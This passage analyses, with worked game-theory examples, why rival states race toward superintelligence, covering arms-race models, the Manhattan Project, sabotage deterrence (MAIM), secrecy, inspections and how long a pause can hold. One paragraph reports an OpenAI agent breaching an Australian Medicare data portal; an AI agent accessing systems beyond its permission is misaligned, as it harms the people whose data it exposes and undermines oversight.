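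The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this kind of trap in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. What one state does to protect itself can make others less safe, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack was easier than defence and when states couldn't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. Defensive AI may also be hard to tell from offensive AI, because a model that finds security flaws in a country's own software can find them in its rival's.

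The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that a small doubt about the other side's intentions can start an arms race. In their model, each government almost certainly prefers that neither side arm, but there is a small chance that it wants to arm whatever the other does. Neither side knows which kind of government it faces. Under some conditions, this doubt makes an arms race certain.

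A simplified example shows how this can happen. Each government is one of four kinds and knows only its own.

| Kind of government | Probability | Largest chance of rival defection it will tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to win | 5% | None: it always defects |
| Very fearful | 10% | 4% |
| Fearful | 20% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 65% | 33% |

Because some governments always defect, the chance of defection is at least 5 percent. That is too high for very fearful governments, so they defect too, and the chance rises to 15 percent. Fearful governments then defect, which raises the chance to 35 percent, just above what an ordinary government will tolerate. Two ordinary governments therefore race, even though each was 95 percent sure that the other preferred restraint.

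If 15 percent of governments were fearful and 70 percent were ordinary, the chance of defection would stop rising at 30 percent and ordinary governments would keep the agreement. But if a breakthrough came so close that they would tolerate only a one-sixth chance of defection, they would defect too.

Katzke and Futerman suggest, more hopefully, that two governments could build trust by showing each other they are reliably rational, since a rational government would have no reason to cheat. In the example, however, the ordinary governments defect because they are rational. They need evidence of what kind of government they face, or inspections that show what it is doing.

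Talking may provide some of that evidence. Baliga and Sjöström found that if governments determined to arm are rare enough, communication beforehand can make a race very unlikely, even though either side can lie. But public statements can increase the fear. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

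### When a rival is about to grow stronger

In a 1995 article, James Fearon offered a related explanation for striking first, tracing some wars to a commitment problem. A rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining rival may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell extended the argument to show why the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

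Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 a year, and a payoff a year away counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today. Owning all of it forever is then worth 10. The winner of a war would take everything, but fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 3. One country is declining. It has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so war is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to it. Next year its chance will be 20 percent and war will be worth 2 − 3 = −1, so its rival could take everything without a fight. The most the rival can hand over now is this year's entire share, which is worth only 1. It can promise more later, but the declining country can't enforce the promise, so it attacks.

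A slower decline would make peace possible. If the country's chance of winning fell only to 55 percent, war next year would still be worth 2.5, so its rival would have to leave it at least that much. Peace could then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, which is better than fighting now. The prospect of greater damage from war would also favor peace. In the original case, the declining country wouldn't attack if the damage it suffered from war exceeded 5, which is one reason to expect fewer such wars between nuclear powers.

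In this example, the rival grows stronger without choosing to. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, instead considers states that decide whether to arm. If others can see the decision clearly, the threat of war deters arming and peace holds. If they can't, a state may try to arm in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that wasn't arming. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

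Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a strong state that receives only unreliable signs of a weaker state's progress towards a new weapon. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Bas and Coe found that the estimated time until the weapon was ready predicted preventive war better than the existence of a programme did. A revised forecast could therefore be more dangerous than the discovery of an AI project. Leaders who tolerated a rival's project when they thought it was five years from success might stop tolerating it once they thought it was six months away.

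Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. The United States and China also seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think leaders might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This would be especially likely if they could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, with each generation of AI rapidly building a better one. Breaking a restraint agreement is much less dangerous than starting a war, so a government that would never attack might still start to race.

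Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a mistaken fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could be enough to make a state act.

### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

Better information could prevent such mistakes, but it could also show two rivals that they are about equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

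The teams also feel a degree of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. When e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill matter more, and cutting corners matter less. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
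|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, teams are safest when they don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were roughly in that position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Researchers close to a breakthrough would know much more.

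A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. When enmity (e) is 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 takes no risk. When enmity is lower and skill matters less, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge, as in the fourth row.

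In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 99 percent chance if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be nearly level cut back sharply on safety. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge usually reduces the risk.

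Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive if the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and less so if researchers still have to find an idea that works. It could be dangerous for two countries to learn that they were level if a breakthrough in AI required only more computing power and a known method, but this would probably do less harm if both still lacked a crucial idea.

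How hostile the rivals are also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap between the rivals makes the race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when hostility is high.

Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when rivals can't judge each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competitors in a hurry already cut corners on safety and security. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support Kreps's case for transparency in races where luck can still determine the winner, but they don't show that speed would help. They also suggest a problem for restraint agreements, because inspections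 that reassure two countries about compliance could reveal that they would be evenly matched in a race.

### Fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear that Germany would build them first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The American government didn't know how far German scientists had got.

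Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty partly explains why the project put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in July 1945.

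Germany was never close to building a bomb. In 1942, its army concluded that nuclear research wouldn't produce a weapon in time to affect the war. German scientists continued to work on a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. An Allied intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what the scientists had done. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from papers seized in Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

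By then the American project employed more than 100,000 people, and it carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost none of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Einstein as saying he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

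The United States had no agreement to break, so the case is evidence only of how fear can start a race. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what was known in 1939. If S is −94, to represent defeat by a nuclear-armed Nazi Germany, the limit on f is 2 percent, and nobody could have been 98 percent sure that Germany wasn't trying to build a bomb. But the project continued after that fear had ended, and fear of falling behind the Soviet Union later helped persuade the United States to build the hydrogen bomb.

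The Allies tried to stop the German nuclear programme as well as stay ahead of it. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German reactor experiments. American bombers attacked the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water. Germany had set aside its effort to build a bomb before any of these attacks.

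### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent an AI race. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state started a project aggressively aimed at dominating AI, its rivals would disable that project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the project's data centres.

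*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the reasoning with the United States as the country trying to build superintelligence. If China expects to lose its power as a result, it will sabotage the American project. The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war, and so will not build superintelligence alone. IAPS distinguishes this prediction from the further claim that the safest course is for both countries to advance slowly under a continuing threat of sabotage. That claim could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

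In the trust dilemma, being able to stop a rival makes it safer to hold back. If this ability raised S from −6 to 3, a state could tolerate a two-thirds chance that its rival defects, instead of one sixth. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up.

In the simplest version of Root's model, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore carry out attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of such attacks will prevent them.

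A threat of sabotage could also reward the side that moves first. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could block the attack, according to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The essay draws on an earlier RAND commentary on MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Each side would be unsure when the other's project had become dangerous and would watch for signs with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

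The incentive to strike early depends on how quickly the response window closes. Suppose a state believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has begun a breakout. A successful breakout would mean a loss of 20 for the state. An attack would mean a loss of 5 and, if launched now, would have a 70 percent chance of stopping a breakout. The expected loss from attacking now is therefore 5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 8. The state could instead wait until it knows whether the breakout is real, and attack only if it is.

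If a later attack would work just as well, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × (5 + 0.3 × 20) = 5.5, so the state waits. If a later attack would have only a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.5 × (5 + 0.7 × 20) = 9.5, so the state attacks at once, even though there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is innocent. Waiting is worthwhile only if a later attack has at least a 45 percent chance of succeeding.

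A state could lose its chance to sabotage a rival's AI project as projects become more secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states could no longer use cyberattacks or covert sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the arrangement would be stable only within a narrow range of security, with projects secure enough to keep their AI from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. The institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt to advanced AI development, thinks projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough today because they need many thousands of chips. But it rates the risk of war under such an arrangement as high.

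States could try to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Mueller points out that such threats work poorly against cyberattacks, covert sabotage or assassinations, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances instead of trying to prevent them. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. These measures would make falling behind less dangerous. If they raised S from 0 to 2, the chance of defection a state could tolerate would rise from one third to one half. But protecting data centres from attack would also make it harder for a rival to stop US AI development. A rival that relied on sabotage for its own safety would have a reason to strike before the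 United States finished protecting them.

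## Why does secrecy grow as a breakthrough nears?

A state that fears sabotage of its AI project can protect the project by hiding it. Secrecy also keeps rivals from copying a new method and delays their response if the state breaks a restraint agreement. These benefits grow as the project nears a decisive result.

In the earlier breakout example, mutual restraint is worth 10, an open race 4 and an unanswered success T. Suppose a country that breaks the agreement has a 10 percent chance of succeeding unanswered if it works openly and 40 percent if it works in secret. Secrecy also lowers its payoff by 5, because a small, isolated team works more slowly. If T is 16, the higher chance of success adds 0.3 × (16 − 4) = 3.6, which is less than the 5 lost. If T rises to 100, it adds 0.3 × (100 − 4) = 28.8, which far exceeds the loss.

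Meanwhile, the rival needs to see more of the country's work. To make defection unprofitable, the rival has to keep the chance of an unanswered success below 50 percent when T is 16, but below about 6 percent when T is 100. The country therefore tries hardest to hide its work when the agreement depends most on monitoring.

### What a rival can still see

Some parts of an AI project are hard to hide. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and satellites can photograph the data centres that house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes finding hidden data centres from the harder task of checking how known ones are used. A satellite image can show that a building exists and perhaps that it is running hot, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The paper treats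 such images as a supplement to closer checks, many of which rely on equipment that nobody has built or thoroughly tested.

They also limit themselves to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A new algorithm may be a short piece of code. A few researchers can test it on far fewer chips, and the result may never leave the company.

Secrecy matters more as a breakthrough approaches. A rival can watch a data centre being built over many months and estimate its computing power. But if the last step is an idea that makes existing chips far more useful, rivals will see no physical change when somebody finds it.

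### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, before any government had a bomb project. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the story from letters, cables and interviews. Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

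In January 1939, Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this secret. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might cable in a few weeks to propose a halt to publication.

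No cable came, and in March Joliot's team reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard's and Fermi's groups had just found the same thing. Szilard later recalled thinking that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller talked a reluctant Fermi into asking the journal to delay publication.

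By early April, they and their friends had most of a restraint agreement in place. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, as did a group in Washington working on the same problem.

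Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also expected the results to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

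An American news service made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb, instead blames a letter in *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the plan. On either account, Joliot was reacting to what only appeared to be a breach.

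Columbia then gave up and let its papers be published. On 22 April, the French published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

American physicists accepted secrecy a year later, when they had more to hide. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists then measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to hold back a paper.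 He did not realise that it described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route without seeing its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, with no government involvement.

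The results had become more dangerous, but the war had also come closer. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were overrunning France at the time. We therefore can't tell from this case how much secrecy physicists would have accepted because of the results alone.

### What silence gives away

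Secrecy about fission research backfired by making Soviet scientists suspect that other countries were building a bomb. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and nobody in the United States responded. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a Soviet scientist's later remark that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. In 1942, according to the Linda Hall Library, Flerov searched the journals for recent work on fission and found that no one in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western allies must be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

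Flerov was right about the United States and Britain but largely wrong about Germany, where physicists were just as silent even though the army gave up on a bomb that year.

The Soviet government had other warnings besides Flerov's letter. Boris Dyakov's 2013 history of the Ioffe Institute's atomic work notes that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had a British report on the military use of atomic energy. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. The Soviet Union was also trying to stop the German army from reaching Moscow. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence arrived about German work. Dyakov reports that one of Flerov's letters reached the official in charge of science, but that nobody knows what became of the originals.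 The Soviet government had other reasons for suspicion, which silence probably strengthened.

We can work out how much a government should read into a rival's silence. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent estimate that the rival is sprinting for a breakthrough. Researchers go silent in 90 percent of sprints, but also in 30 percent of normal periods, perhaps to protect a product or because they have nothing to report. Once they go silent, the probability of a sprint is

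(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 percent

If a rival's silence implies a one-in-four chance that it has defected, a government that can tolerate a one-in-three chance will keep the agreement. If a breakthrough is so close that the government can tolerate only a one-in-six chance, the same silence will make it defect, even though the rival is probably still complying.

The answer depends heavily on how often researchers are silent in normal periods:

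| Silence in normal periods | Chance of a sprint after silence | Chance of a sprint if publication continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |

Silence is alarming if researchers usually publish, but if they are often silent anyway, it causes less fear and a real sprint is harder to notice. A government that understood this could have its researchers keep publishing minor papers during a sprint. If that cut the frequency of silence during sprints from 90 to 50 percent, then in the middle row, silence would raise the estimate to only about 16 percent.

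### How open are AI companies?

Leading AI companies already keep much of their work secret. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But by April 2025, its AI lab, Google DeepMind, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times. Companies also keep stronger models for internal use, so testing a company's public models shows rivals only the minimum it can do.

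Even outsiders invited to assess AI companies see little of their work. In 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, studied the risk of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of its employees described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question METR asked had to have an obvious link to that risk, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information. These limits applied even though the companies had agreed to take part and METR wasn't working for a rival government.

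Governments can also be slow to learn of accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The delay doesn't mean OpenAI was hiding a technical advance. But if a friendly government can wait three months to learn of a breach of its own systems, China can hardly count on prompt news of what happens inside an American laboratory.

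Most of this secrecy has commercial or legal causes, so AI is closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. A laboratory's silence is therefore weak evidence of a sprint, and a government that wants to know more needs access to the laboratory itself.

### When inspection is itself a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors learn more than whether a state is arming, and some of it would help in a war. They reason that fear of secret cheating can't explain this rarity on its own, because a state can prove it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access.

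In their model, one state can secretly work on a new weapon while another monitors it. The work costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and everyone learns of a success at once. If the work hasn't succeeded yet, the monitoring state detects it with probability q. Let g be what the cheat gains from success compared with being caught, and v what the agreement saves the two sides together by avoiding an arms race or a war. An agreement that relies only on spying and satellites can deter cheating if

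δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]v ≥ δλg − k

The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. The left side is the largest reward the other state can afford to offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light and forfeits it. With a discount factor of 0.9, v at 2 and k at 0.1, the condition requires the following chances of detection:

| Chance that secret work succeeds in a period | Gain from success | Detection needed |
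|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 31% |
| 20% | 8 | 68% |

Coe and Vaynman use the term "transparency requirement" for how much a state must reveal to show that it is complying with an arms agreement. This requirement rises when the weapon is quicker to build or more decisive, and an approaching AI breakthrough might be both.

If spying isn't good enough, the arming state can admit inspectors, but they must not learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the monitoring state and a conflict is worth 7. Its spies would catch cheating 20 percent of the time, but it needs 70 percent. If every extra 10 points of detection revealed enough to make a conflict worth 0.4 more, the conflict would end up worth 9 and the agreement would survive. If every 10 points added 0.8, the conflict would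 end up worth 11, more than the agreement. The inspected state could then safely allow only about 57 percent detection, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes were over, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

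Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work, and when the same sites hold other secrets. AI research fits this description well. An inspector who reads a company's training code to check that it is allowed also learns how to write it. As that code gets closer to a breakthrough, the agreement needs more detection, but the company's government also stands to lose more by letting anyone look. For this reason, Baker and colleagues concentrate on ways to check a computation without exposing the model, data or code.

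If such methods worked perfectly, a state would see any breach immediately and learn nothing else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that state could always reach an agreement with its rival, however decisive the weapon and however slow its own response. If the rival cheated, the state would be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. But the model assumes that secret work has only a modest chance of success in any one period. That assumption would fail if a breakthrough could arrive between one inspection and the next.

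### Making all frontier research public

Another approach is to make AI research public, so that inspectors have no research secrets to steal. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, proposed this in 2026 as part of a plan for a US-China deal. Anyone could see what any AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Customer data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay private.

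The METR employee argues in Planned Obsolescence that openness would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive to complain, could point out violations as they happened. Everyone would also get the same information, so inspection would no longer give one side an advantage.

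The rule would still hurt whichever side was ahead. The same essay concedes that companies would have to give up enormously valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A government that expects to reach a breakthrough first would be giving away the most, so the rule would be far easier to get accepted years ahead than at the last moment.

Openness could also spread the methods that the agreement is meant to contain. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader warned that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The reader preferred almost the opposite rule, with advanced methods restricted to vetted researchers, and with China and the United States each keeping officials in the other's laboratories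 at all times. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge.

The effect of publishing depends on whether small groups can make such a discovery. A third participant thought it unlikely, estimating that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, publication mostly helps people who are watching the big projects, but if not, a single paper could put the breakthrough within reach of people outside any agreement. The plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms but doesn't ban researchers from sharing their findings.

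Published results also have to be interpreted. An essay by Algorism, drafted with the help of AI systems, points out that somebody still has to decide whether a rival's ambiguous result is harmless or a reason to escalate. Two governments could read the same paper and disagree about how close it brought its authors to a breakthrough.

The rule would be weakest against a secret government project. Szilard argued in 1939 that if the Americans stopped publishing and Joliot didn't, they would learn his results while keeping theirs from him. A secret project would have the same advantage over the whole world, because it could use everyone else's research without publishing its own. Other governments might notice that well-known scientists had stopped publishing, which would be much stronger evidence if nearly everyone else still published. If the project relied on unknown scientists, those governments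 would again have to look for its chips and electricity use.

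## How long can a pause hold while computing power grows?

A pause can stop two countries from training stronger models while both go on installing chips. The later one of them starts a secret project, the more computing power it will have, and the less time it will need to overtake the other's frozen models. The other country will then have less time to find the project and respond. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, two countries agree to pause for 36 months but can sustain the agreement only through month 18.9.

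### Why the follower catches up faster

In the example, a follower is six months behind the leader, which stops once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. A follower that breaks the pause does its own research and also picks up what the leader has learned. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies can do this by training their models on the output of American ones and by stealing algorithms and models.

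Gan calls this borrowing "diffusion" and assumes it closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion therefore slows as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. That is why the follower, though only six months behind, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The follower's own research goes faster the later it starts. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, and research needs four times as much of it to go twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. Let G be the gap, a the amount of it that the follower's own research closes in a month, and b the share that diffusion closes in a month. If a stays constant during the chase, the catch-up time is

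ln(1 + bG/a) / b

With b at 0.133 and bG/a at 3.92, the formula gives 12 months. After a year of compliance, a has doubled and the result falls to 8.2 months. After two years, a has quadrupled and it falls to 5.1. Gan's full simulation, in which research also speeds up during the chase, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. G stays the same throughout, so a government that compared the two countries' best models would see no change.

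An inspection standard that works in the first month of a pause can fail a year later as computing power grows. Suppose inspectors promise to find any breakout within 12 months. If the follower starts a breakout in month 12 of the pause and the inspectors find it ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

### What will each side pay for monitoring?

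At each review date, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or advance in secret. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race openly.

Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and complete control of the outcome at 4, so surviving with an equal share of control is worth 3 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

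| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing unanswered (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Open race (R) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Holding back while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. Let m be the rate at which monitoring exposes a breakout, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. A breakout then goes undetected with probability e^(−mw). By the general limit on a breakout's chance of success, cheating doesn't pay as long as

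e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) / (T − R) = 1.5 / 2.2 = 68 percent

which means that m has to be at least 0.383/w.

A country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5. One that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time. Inspectors need to catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time to make the expected payoff from cheating equal to that from complying (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5). If they have 12 months to catch a breakout, a detection rate of 0.032 per month is enough. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to discover one.

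Two out of three breakouts would still succeed. Cutting the success rate to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, far more than the agreement is worth to it.

Monitoring costs each country 27 for each finding per month. The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. That is enough monitoring only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, they would rather race than pay.

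| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the burden of doing so (1.80) would exceed the benefit (1.5).

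### What moves the date?

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

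At half the cost, the agreement doesn't fail at month 31.8, because by then the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed first. At twice the cost, the countries would need a 13.8-month window, but they start with only 12 months.

The leader's response window is the time a rival needs to catch up minus the time the leader takes to restart. Each month the leader spends preparing to restart shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. A government could restart faster by keeping its research teams together and its restart plans up to date, although a rival might mistake that for preparing to cheat.

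The rivals' relative strength matters even more. In the main example, the follower's own research goes only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would at the same capability. Gan tried higher speeds for the follower, reducing diffusion to keep the lag at six months.

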